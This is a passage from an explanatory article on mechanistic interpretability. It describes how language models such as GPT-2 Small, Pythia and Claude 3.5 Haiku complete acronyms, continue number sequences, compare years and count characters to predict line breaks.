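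Patching the MLPs had no relevant effect, as expected for a task that requires moving information between positions. Patching the heads one by one identified heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, which García-Carrasco's team named letter movers. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Head 8.11 attends mostly from the last letter written to the capital of the next word. The attention patterns of the other three are noisier, and 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to the end of the previous word, here "nee".

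The weights of a head show what it writes when it attends to a given letter. Let e_a be the vector for token a, and let W_V and W_O be the two matrices that determine what the head copies. If the head attends only to a, then, leaving out some rescaling, it adds

e_a W_V W_O e_bᵀ

to the score of token b, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them. In a head that copies letters, this value should be largest when a and b are the same letter. For head 8.11 alone, the pattern is faint. For the four letter movers added together it is clear, provided that a is a capital with a space before it. That is the conversion the task needs, with " L" going in and "L" coming out. The calculation uses no prompts at all, so the choice of nouns cannot have influenced it. On the actual prompts, head 8.11 raised the score of the right letter more when it attended more strongly to that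 letter's word.

### Choosing the right word

The prompt contains three capitals that the letter movers could copy. To see how the model selects one, García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the letters already written from "(CK" to "(BJ", keeping their number at two. Patching in the resulting activations at the last position lowered the score considerably at every layer. The model therefore does not rely only on the number of letters already written. The identity of the last letter, K, also helps direct attention to the word after "Knee".

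Another experiment kept the letters and replaced the earlier words, so that the prompt became "The Ego Icy Lender (CK". The score fell less, but the experiment revealed a second, weaker route. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token or one close to it, and they carry information about the K of "Knee" forward to " L". Head 5.8 then carries it to the end of the prompt, with help from 8.11 and 10.10. Both routes carry the same information, that the previous initial was K. The written letter is the easier source because it is already at the position where the model makes its prediction, which probably explains why replacing the words lowered the score less.

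| Heads | Attend from | Attend mainly to | Information they carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | the capital of a word | the token before it, or one nearby | the initial of the previous word |
| 5.8 | the last letter written | the end of the previous word and the next capital | the initial of the previous word |
| 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 | the last letter written | the next capital | the letter to write |

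The two routes may combine when an attention head compares the current position with earlier ones. A head's attention to an earlier token j depends on the dot product q · k_j, where the vector q is computed at the current position and k_j at the earlier one. If the representation of " L" contains information about the K before it, its k_j can match a q computed from the final "K", and the head attends to " L". Induction heads work similarly, but they copy the token immediately after the match, while these heads have to skip "nee" and find the next capital.

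The patching experiments are consistent with such a match but do not test it directly. If the model does use one, names with a repeated initial should be harder for it. In "The Cane Cot Lender (C", for example, both "Cot" and "Lender" follow a word that begins with C.

### Finding the first word

When the prompt ends at the opening bracket, the model has no earlier letter to use and has to find the first word by its position. GPT-2 marks each token's place in the text by adding a vector called the positional embedding. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the positional embeddings of " C" and " L", the capitals of the first and third words, and the attention of head 8.11 hardly changed. They got similar results with other pairs and with the other letter movers.

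Position is also available from attention itself. A head's attention weights at any position add up to 1, and a token can attend only to itself and to what came before it. Later tokens therefore spread their attention over more candidates, and the share that goes to the start marker tends to fall. Suppose a head gives the marker a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. With n other tokens available, the marker's share is

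e³ / (e³ + n).

This comes to 0.91 at " C", where n is 2, to 0.83 at " K", where n is 4, and to 0.77 at " L", where n is 6. Later heads could work out a word's place from these shares. (The same dilution can also encode a count.)

To test this, the team swapped how much attention " C" and " L" gave to the marker, first in one head at a time, then together in all the heads where the swap had lowered the logit difference by at least 1 per cent. The combined swap changed where head 8.11 attended, most of all for the first letter of the acronym. Swapping the positional embeddings as well moved the average choice from the first letter to the third. Since the attention swap alters only two numbers in each head, and swapping the positional embeddings alone had almost no effect, this is good evidence that the model takes position largely from attention to the marker.

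Swapping neighbouring words had little effect, as expected if their shares are as close as in the example above. The second and third letters also depended less on position, because by then the model could use the letters already written.

### How much the eight heads explain

The average logit difference of 2.22, or odds of about 9 to 1 over the strongest wrong letter, covers all three letters of the acronym. García-Carrasco and colleagues also express it as a probability difference of about 90.2 per cent, which is easy to mistake for an accuracy. The figure comes from

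e^2.22 / (1 + e^2.22) = 0.902,

which is the right letter's share of the probability when it has a single competitor. It has 25. On a prompt with exactly this logit difference, the right letter could have anything from 27 per cent of the probability on capital letters, if all the wrong letters were equally strong, to just over 90 per cent, if only one of them mattered.

The mean logit difference doesn't determine how many answers are right, either. If the difference were 6.00 on half of the predictions and −1.56 on the other half, the mean would still be 2.22, but the model would choose the wrong letter half the time.

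The team then checked whether the eight heads are enough for the task. They replaced every head's output with its average over all the prompts, which made the logit difference negative. Then they restored the circuit's heads one at a time. Restoring head 8.11 raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight heads restored and the other 136 still averaged, the logit difference was slightly higher than the full model's.

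This is a strong result about choosing between letters. However, averaging preserves the format that the prompts share, and the score compares capital letters only with one another. So other parts of the model may well predict that a capital letter comes next, rather than a closing bracket or a lower-case word.

The acronyms in the test prompts are also simpler than real ones. GPT-2's tokenizer splits only 16 per cent of three-letter combinations into single letters. For the rest, such as "ABC", the model has to write two or three letters in one token, so copying one letter at a time cannot be the whole explanation. Real names also often contain words that the acronym leaves out, such as "of". The circuit traced so far doesn't explain how the model handles either case.

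### Heads that also do other work

At least five of the eight heads are also used in other skills. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) collects circuits from earlier research, including one for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token here too, 5.8 is one of the induction heads, and 9.9 copies the right name to the end of the sentence. In another circuit, head 8.11 picks out a year from earlier in the sentence.

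This overlap helps explain how GPT-2 could learn a skill that lowers its average loss so little. Names and repeated phrases are common in ordinary text, so training is likely to produce heads that copy them, and acronyms may need only a modest adjustment to those heads. The roles of heads 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8 in the sentence about Mary and John also fit the idea that the acronym circuit finds its word by matching the previous initial.

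Haklay and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI agents can do this kind of analysis. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the eight acronym heads and had it work out what each one does and sort them into groups. They judged the groupings without relying on human descriptions, by swapping the weights of pairs of heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping two heads that do the same job should change little. They turned the results into a score between −1 and 1, which is higher when heads resemble their own group more than other groups.

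The original research put the letter movers in one group, the previous-token heads in another, and head 5.8 by itself. This grouping scored 0.16, while random groupings averaged −0.18. The agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best of them scored 0.30. The original grouping therefore reflects something real about the heads, though it may not be the best one. The agent started from the same eight heads, so we can't tell from its work whether those are the right eight.

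As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a search for this circuit in another model, or with acronyms of four or more letters. The reverse task, making up a name to fit "CKL", would need a different mechanism because the prompt would contain no words to copy letters from.

### When a token hides its first letter

The main limit of the original experiments is their choice of words. Every test noun had its capital letter as a separate token, so the circuit only had to copy that letter from its input. But most common words are single tokens.

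García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 Small on names of this kind. In "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ", each word is one token, so the model has to supply an A that never appears as a separate letter in the prompt. When they patched in activity from prompts with a different third word, heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 mattered most, so the main letter movers also work when the letter is part of a longer token.

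They then searched for names on which the model fails. Their program started from a name that the model completed correctly, changed the vector for the third word in the direction that made an error more likely, and replaced the result with the nearest real noun. Among 1,000 failures, third words beginning with A were six times more common than in the original data, and those beginning with S were three times more common. Head 10.10 contributed most to these errors, and for both letters it raised the score of Q, for reasons that are unclear. The search identifies the weak letters, but because it was designed to find failures, it doesn't measure how often the model gets ordinary names wrong.

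### Letters in the vectors of whole words

If a head writes "A" when it attends to " Amp", the letter has to be recoverable from the activity at that token. The simplest place for it is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer acts on it. Itzhak and Levy (*Models In a Spelling Bee*, 2021) trained a small network to spell tokens from their embeddings alone, then tested it on tokens it had not seen. The embeddings of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, contained enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

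Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used an easier test. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a probe to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half of the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50. In the main results, the probes scored 84 for GPT-2 and 94 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

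Those scores overstate how much the embeddings encode spelling in general. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the scores apply only to the letter z, which is among the easiest to detect. Token length can also inflate the scores, because a long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter, and a probe can exploit this without detecting anything about spelling. With all letters included and the lengths matched, GPT-2 scored 75.5 per cent and GPT-J 84.0 per cent. The embeddings clearly contain information about letters, but far from a complete spelling.

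The first letter of a token, which is the one acronyms use, is the easiest to recover. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to identify the letter at each position in a token, using four models with around 7 billion parameters. In three of them, probes could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The fourth, Amber, has a much smaller vocabulary, and its accuracy was far lower even for the first letter.

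Smaller models seem to store first letters no worse than larger ones. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, studied 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They placed each test word in a sentence such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", which does not ask about spelling, and trained probes on the activity at the word's own tokens. In every model, the probes identified the first letter better than the best guess from the word's length and its unordered set of letters. Between 53 and 56 per cent of that advantage was present in the embedding, and the layers above added the rest. The advantage did not grow with model size (correlation −0.16). Some of the models were instruction-tuned or distilled, so the results do not reflect next-word training alone.

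### How the letters get into the vectors

Ordinary text doesn't mark " Amp" as a word that begins with A, but a model can get some evidence about spelling from the different ways a tokenizer splits closely related strings. Kaushal and Mahowald show that GPT tokenizers keep " dictionary" whole when a space comes before it but split it into "d" and "ictionary" when there is no space. The plural becomes " diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model predicts better if it treats all of these as forms of one word. Learning the letters is a general way to connect them, and it also works for new splits.

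Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word has more than 200 tokenizations once its variants and misspellings are included. They also tested the idea on simple word vectors, which take much less compute to train than a language model. When they gave 5 per cent of words a random alternative split, the probe's score rose from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50 per cent it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in their small collection of text. Sims, Foster and Nguyen (2025), in *StochasTok*, found a similar benefit in language models. Splitting tokens at random during training made both new and existing models better at counting letters and finding one string inside another.

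Grammar also gives clues about spelling. About 12 per cent of English words contain a y, but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs can guess many of their letters. A probe that received only grammatical information scored 61 in Kaushal and Mahowald's test, against 50 for random vectors. This information probably helps more with the last letters of words than with the first letters that acronyms need, because English marks grammar mostly with suffixes.

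Sato and Sasano separated some of these sources by changing the training text. They trained a model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small on about 13 billion tokens of web text, and their probe detected letters with 66.7 per cent accuracy. In a second version of the text, they replaced each item in the vocabulary with a fixed random string. This preserved grammar and meaning, but words with similar meanings no longer had similar spellings, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent.

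A third version replaced every letter with a random one each time it occurred, so that "she dreams" might become "xwe kmdaws". This left no language to learn from, but the probe still scored 58.2 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

The remaining information comes from the tokenizer's rules. Byte-pair encoding merges pairs of letters in a fixed order of priority. Suppose a word begins with "abcd". If the rule for b and c comes before the rule for c and d, the word may split into "a" and "bcd". If the order is reversed, it may split into "ab" and "cd". Where a token ends therefore depends partly on the letters that follow it, so over billions of tokens, a token's neighbours reveal some of its letters. To confirm this, Sato and Sasano designed a tokenizer with known rules and applied it to the randomised text, which gave an accuracy of 62.4 per cent. When they then replaced the tokens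 at random, which removed any trace of the rules, accuracy dropped to 50.1 per cent.

In one experiment relevant to initials, they cut normal English words into blocks of three letters, regardless of any merging rules, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". For blocks inside a word, the probe reached 80.3 per cent, because English spelling restricts which letters can follow the previous block. For blocks at the start of a word, it scored 50.1 per cent, no better than guessing. With byte-pair encoding, short tokens at the start of a word scored 75.3 per cent. The uneven splits of an ordinary tokenizer may be a large part of the reason that a model can learn the first letters of words. However, the probes looked for letters anywhere in tokens of up to three letters, so the result may not fully apply to the initials of long words.

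### From stored letters to written ones

A probe can find letters that a model never uses, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, provide evidence that a 2-billion-parameter model does use them. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 (a distilled model) a list of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line for another word. They trained a probe for each letter at that word's token and compared the probes with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands.

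One feature in layer 3 activated on most of the tested tokens that start with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model can give that word's first letter. A feature specific to "short" activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe for S about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

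When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for S dropped sharply. Removing only the part of the feature outside the S direction had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the S direction to produce its answer, even though the feature labelled "starts with S" is inactive.

The gap arises because the autoencoder is penalised during training for using too many features. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and each has length 1. If the penalty is the total activity, representing "short" with both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature that points between them represents the word equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, which they call absorption, in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and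 Llama 3.2 1B. An inactive first-letter feature is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent the word's first letter.

Spelling a whole word is much harder than giving its first letter. Hiraoka and Inui left out models of around 3 billion parameters because they could not spell accurately enough to study. Among the larger models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) spelled 94 per cent of tokens correctly and Amber (6.7 billion) spelled 59 per cent, yet all four larger models got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time. For later letters, the probes' accuracy rose sharply in the middle or upper layers, which suggests that the models assemble much of the spelling as they write it.

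Model size seems to matter most at this stage. Acharya and colleagues measured how far probes beat the same baseline at identifying a word's last letter, first at the word itself and then at the end of a question about it. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, the advantage fell from 31 percentage points at the word to 26 at the end of the question. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it rose from 34 to 43. These probe results do not show how the larger model gains the extra information, but they suggest that small models are better at storing letters than at moving them to the position where they have to answer. Acronyms avoid much of this difficulty because they need only the first letter of each word, and GPT-2 Small already has heads that can move it there.

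## Number sequences: naming the next item and comparing sizes

The simplest kind of counting is reciting a sequence, where "4" follows "1, 2, 3" and "Wednesday" follows "Monday, Tuesday". The next item usually hasn't appeared in the text yet, so the model has to derive it from an earlier item, which the copying heads that complete acronyms can't do alone.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports attention heads that help produce the next item in several kinds of sequence. Pythia-1.4B continues "If this is 1, the next is" with "2", and "If this is January, the next is" with "February". One of its heads, 12.0, raises the score of the next item for numerals, months and several other sequences.

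### How a successor head maps an item to the next

A successor head reads an item after the model's first MLP has processed it. If m_a is that MLP's output for token a, and u_b is the vector the model uses to score token b, a head that attends only to a adds

m_a W_V W_O u_bᵀ

to the score of b, leaving out some rescaling. This is the calculation that identified the letter movers in GPT-2 Small, with the first MLP included.

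Gould and colleagues tested attention heads on eight kinds of token: numerals up to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a head that passes for more than half is called a successor head.

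Attention heads that help name the next item in a sequence have been found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B the skill is concentrated in head 12.0, which scores eight times as high as the next best head.

The first MLP does not produce the successor by itself. When Gould's team translated its output directly into predictions, fewer than 1 per cent were successors. "Sunday" tended to give "morning", and "first" gave "time", both common continuations in text.

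### A shared code for position

A head that uses one matrix for both months and numerals would benefit from a shared code for position. Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps to split each item's vector into a part for its position and a part for the kind of sequence. Adding the position part of "III" to the sequence part of "January" gave a vector that decoded as "March", although the maps had not been trained on Roman numerals. The method failed only for the numerals I, V and X, which the model apparently treats as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet.

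However, the separation is incomplete. The successor head produced the right next item from these recombined vectors in only 12.5 per cent of the Roman numeral cases, compared with 90 per cent for new pairings of familiar items.

Part of the code for an item's position depends on the last digit of that position. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find ten "mod 10" features, one for each remainder after division by 10. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained only on numerals identified the remainder correctly for 94 of 102 other items. Its errors included January, December and three days of the week.

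The team then subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, which made the head favour "eighth", as it would for "seventh". Swapping in a larger digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Swapping in a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head favours later items over earlier ones, a bias that the mod 10 features lack. Edits also failed for days and letters. The features are therefore only part of the mechanism.

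### What the head contributes on ordinary text

To measure how much the head helps prediction, Gould's team took 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and recorded any rise in the loss. They used a generous definition of succession, counting any case where the correct token was the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attended most. These cases accounted for 38.2 per cent of the reduction in loss due to the head, and other ways of removing its direct or total effect gave between 27 and 33 per cent. These percentages are shares of this one head's effect, not of the model's total loss.

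The same Pythia-1.4B head also helps with acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". It therefore contributes to acronym tokens of more than one letter, which the GPT-2 Small circuit does not explain.

Numbered lists are the clearest everyday use of succession. On each of 64 prompts that stopped where the next number or letter was due, removing head 12.0 lowered the correct answer's score more than removing any other head. But the head increments a label and doesn't count the items. After three items labelled 1, 2 and 7, a head that worked this way would raise the score of "8". A model can therefore continue a numbered list correctly and still fail to count the items in an unnumbered one.

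### A circuit shared by numerals, number words and months

A successor head also needs other components to direct it to the right item. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, traced these components in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that mention three people born in February, March and April and stop just before a fourth person's birth month. Matching prompts replaced the months with numerals or number words from 1 to 12. The score was the logit difference between the correct next item and the last item shown.

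Lan and colleagues found a separate circuit for each kind of sequence, then looked for components that the circuits shared. The table shows how much the score dropped when they removed each important head from the circuits.

| Head | Probable role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | detects repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 1.5 | links items of the same kind | 28% | 19% | not listed |
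| 4.4 | links items that are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | carries sequence information to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | promotes the next item | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Removing the MLP in layer 9 reduced performance by more than 90 per cent on all three tasks. In most prompts, the right answer became the model's leading candidate only after this MLP, so Lan and colleagues attribute most of the succession step to it and suggest that head 9.1 may only boost the result or act as a backup. The MLP reads the residual stream just after head 9.1 has written to it, so it could also be completing a step that the head began.

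Head 9.1 has a successor score of 87 per cent for the numerals 1 to 97 and 91 per cent for number words. The average head scores about 3 per cent on each. These scores aren't comparable with Gould's, because Lan and colleagues counted a success if the next item was among the head's top five tokens, while Gould's test required it to rank first among items of the same kind. Given "six", for example, head 9.1 ranks "seventh" and "eighth" above "seven".

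Removing head 9.1 reduces the score on months by 43 per cent, even though the head doesn't turn one month into the next. For 31 per cent of months, it instead gives the next ordinal, such as "third" for "February". Perhaps a later component converts "third" into "March", which would fit Gould's finding that position and kind of sequence are partly separate. Nobody has tested that conversion directly.

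The three tasks also share circuitry unevenly. With only the numerals circuit active, GPT-2 Small achieved 114 per cent of the full model's score on months. With only the months circuit, it kept 44 per cent of its score on numerals and 32 per cent on number words. As a control, Lan's team tried the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. It scored below zero on all three tasks even though it included every MLP, so the shared attention heads matter too.

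*Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, a forum post, reports that two attention heads are responsible for most of the model's ability to complete "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", and that the result extends to months and numbers. That prompt names only one day, so the model doesn't have to pick out a sequence from the surrounding words.

Lan and colleagues could not get GPT-2 Small to continue number words past "twenty", even when they supplied the start of "twenty-one". They kept only prompts on which the right answer was at least twice as probable as the wrong one, so the circuit explains the model's successes but reveals little about how often it succeeds.

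### Comparing two years

Sometimes text calls for any larger number instead of the next one. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They generated 10,000 such prompts with 120 nouns and start years across seven centuries, leaving out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token. If s is the last two digits of the start year and p_y is the probability of ending y, the score is

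Σ_{y>s} p_y − Σ_{y≤s} p_y.

On average, GPT-2 Small gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. If all its probability fell on two-digit endings, that would mean about 91 per cent on valid years and 9 per cent on invalid ones. The probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, probably because few wars last longer.

To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced the start year with one ending in 01 and sent this altered input along one path at a time. Any component that relied on the start year from that path would then promote endings that were too early. They found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the last token, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 process it. MLPs 9 and 10 promote years after the start year, MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after it, and MLP 8 works mainly through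 the other three.

These MLPs make the comparison by combining neurons, since no single neuron can make it alone. When the start year is s, each neuron adds a(s)w(y) to the score of ending y, where a(s) is the neuron's activation and w(y) is its fixed preference for that ending. Changing the start year changes only a(s), which can strengthen, weaken or reverse the neuron's preferences but can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57. The cutoff can move when the contributions of many neurons are summed. In MLP 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of the right cutoff, and adding more neurons sharpened it.

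The score was 72.7 per cent, nearly nine-tenths of the original, when only the circuit had access to the real start year. It fell to −36.6 per cent when everything except the circuit had access to it. This is strong evidence that the circuit does the comparison in these sentences.

The circuit also works in some other contexts. Using only the original circuit, GPT-2 Small kept 98.8 per cent of its performance on sentences with "started in" and "ended in", and 88.9 per cent on price ranges such as "$1732 to $17". On a rising list of years it kept 67.8 per cent, or 90.3 per cent after Hanna's team added an MLP and two heads to the circuit.

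Other prompts activate the circuit when they shouldn't. If an event "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts a later year when it should predict an earlier one, and it makes the same mistake with years BC. The prompt "1732 is smaller than 17" does call for a larger number, but the model uses different components and repeats 32. A model that fully understood numerical order should handle all of these cases. The circuit is more flexible than a set of memorized sentences, but it could still contain a table of which end years are greater than which start years.

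### Retests in newer models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, repeated both tasks in three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. All three completed the year sentences correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. On sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers, they named the next item 76 to 81 per cent of the time.

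The models relied on different heads. Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended most strongly from the end of the prompt to the start year. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia and by less than one point in OLMo, although OLMo's preference for later years over earlier ones weakened. In OLMoE, accuracy fell by 5 points, while removing a set of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 6. This test did not include the MLPs, which do the comparing in GPT-2 Small.

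To study how the models name the next item in a sequence, Xu selected attention heads that attend to the current item. Removing five of them lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer, the first, lowered it by 58 on average, because almost everything the model does depends on that layer. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads had little effect, while removing the previous-token heads lowered the score by 58 points.

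These results revise the earlier account but don't refute it. Gould and colleagues defined successor heads by what they output, while Xu chose heads by where they attend, so OLMoE may well have a successor head that Xu's selection missed. But models with the same skill and the same accuracy clearly don't have to share a circuit, and the head numbers found in GPT-2 Small apply only to that model.

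### Numbers as positions on circles

Work on arithmetic suggests a broader form for the mod 10 code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Pythia-6.9B. After the first layer, the vector for a number a is close to a fixed linear transformation of

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

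The first entry places the number on a line, and each pair after it places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps. The circle with a period of 10 corresponds to the last digit, as the mod 10 features do. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Models use a related curved code for their position in a line of text.

When numbers are placed on circles, adding them means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 37 lies seven-tenths of the way round and 25 lies five-tenths. The sum is one full turn and two-tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles add up to 62 hundredths of a turn, which gives 62. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so the last digit is much easier to read from the period-10 circle.

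Adding 1 rotates the smaller circle by 36 degrees. Rotating by a fixed angle means multiplying by a fixed matrix, and an attention head also multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. This could explain how one successor head increments so many numerals, though that is a conjecture.

The evidence for addition is causal. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, one of the three models, a problem with the wrong first number, then patched in activity for the right one. The real activity raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, a reconstruction from the helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Attention heads move the two numbers to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. How the MLPs combine the angles is still unknown. For multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, a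 general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions worked better than the helix, so the vectors must contain other useful information about numbers.

Months also form a circle, and patterns in ordinary text can explain why. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. A 12-by-12 table of these frequencies therefore has sine and cosine waves as its basic patterns, and the slowest pair places the months in order around a circle. Word vectors that capture these frequencies acquire the same circle without being taught the calendar. The circle remains even after every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because the use of other words also varies with the time of year. Storan, Tolias and Miolane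 (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other kinds of symmetry.

A model with such a circle does not necessarily use it to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama answers questions about months, weekdays and hours with base-10 addition. To find the month five months after October, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March. Accuracy was 65 per cent for months and 71 per cent for both weekdays and hours, compared with 97 per cent for plain sums. Gould's earlier experiments with mod 10 features also suggested base-10 addition, because the feature for 1 behaved like November, the 11th month, and not like January.

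A network can learn to continue a number sequence without any numbers in its training data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a 300-million-parameter model only on artificial sequences from randomly generated rules, then had it read numerals counting up from 2. When no carry was needed, it was predicting the next numeral exactly by the time the numerals had three digits. It took until four digits to handle carries, and until five to handle carries across several nines. It also learned to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers, but after 8,192 examples its accuracy was 97 per cent when one number was half the other and only 68 per cent when they differed by a fifteenth. A model can therefore continue a number sequence by using a general ability to infer rules from a long prompt. GPT-2 Small has only a few words of context in the year and month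 sentences, so it has to rely much more on what training has stored in its weights.

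## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

Wrapped text doesn't state the numbers that determine where its lines end. To predict a line break, a model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

Earlier lines give only a range for the line width. In the example that begins "The harbour was quiet when the boat", the width is at least 35, the length of the first line, but less than 40, because a space and "came" would have brought that line to 40. When the third line reaches 31 characters, a word of four to seven letters may or may not fit.

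Ordinary training text contains many such lines, in source code, e-mail archives, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings. The skill is common enough to form one of the clusters that Michaud and colleagues found in the smallest Pythia model. Counting characters also helps predict the word after a line break. If a line stops nine characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least nine letters, because a shorter word would have fitted.

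Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. In their main example, the width is about 50 characters. The last line is 42 characters long after the words "also called", and the next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit.

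### From token lengths to a running count

The count starts from the token embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, for each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lay roughly on a circle, in order of length, so a token's embedding contains information about its length, much as it does about its first letter.

Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a running count. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so it outputs a weighted average rather than a sum. The heads therefore use the previous line break as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the break. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to some maximum number.

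Suppose that a head attends to the break for the first s tokens and can then cover up to r more. A token has about four characters on average, so the head's output corresponds to roughly

4s characters while it attends to the break, and
4(s + r) characters once it no longer attends to the break at all.

With s = 4 and r = 8, these estimates are 16 and 48. The head also adjusts its output up or down when the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than usual. Each head alone gives a crude estimate, but different heads switch at different points in the line, and their outputs add up to a much finer one. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that the prediction explained 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. The second-layer heads repeat the procedure but can also draw on the first layer's estimate.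 Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this account because attention had four times as much effect on the count.

The result is still approximate. Probes trained to pick out the exact count after these two layers had a typical error of 5 characters.

To see how the model represents the count, Gurnee's team averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay in order along a winding curve. The curve looked like a helix in the first three dimensions. Ten features covered its length, each active over its own range of counts. At the word "called", for example, the features for counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 were both active. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the features represent high counts less precisely than low ones.

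### Why one dimension is not enough

A linear probe predicts the character count from Haiku's activations with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with the model storing the count as one number that grows as the line gets longer, but such a code would have two serious weaknesses.

One reason for the curve is precision. If the vectors for counts 1 to 150 lay at equal steps along a ray, either the last would be 150 times as long as the first, or the steps would be so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each component uses it, which removes most differences in length. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps all the vectors at similar lengths and still separates the counts.

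The other weakness concerns comparison. An attention head compares a count i with a width k through a dot product. If the model stored both as plain numbers along a line, the score would be proportional to

i × k,

which keeps rising with i and has no peak where the line is nearly full. A circle solves this problem. Place count i at the angle 2πi/T and width k at 2πk/T, where T is the number of characters in a full turn. A head's weights can rotate one circle against the other by a fixed amount. The score then becomes

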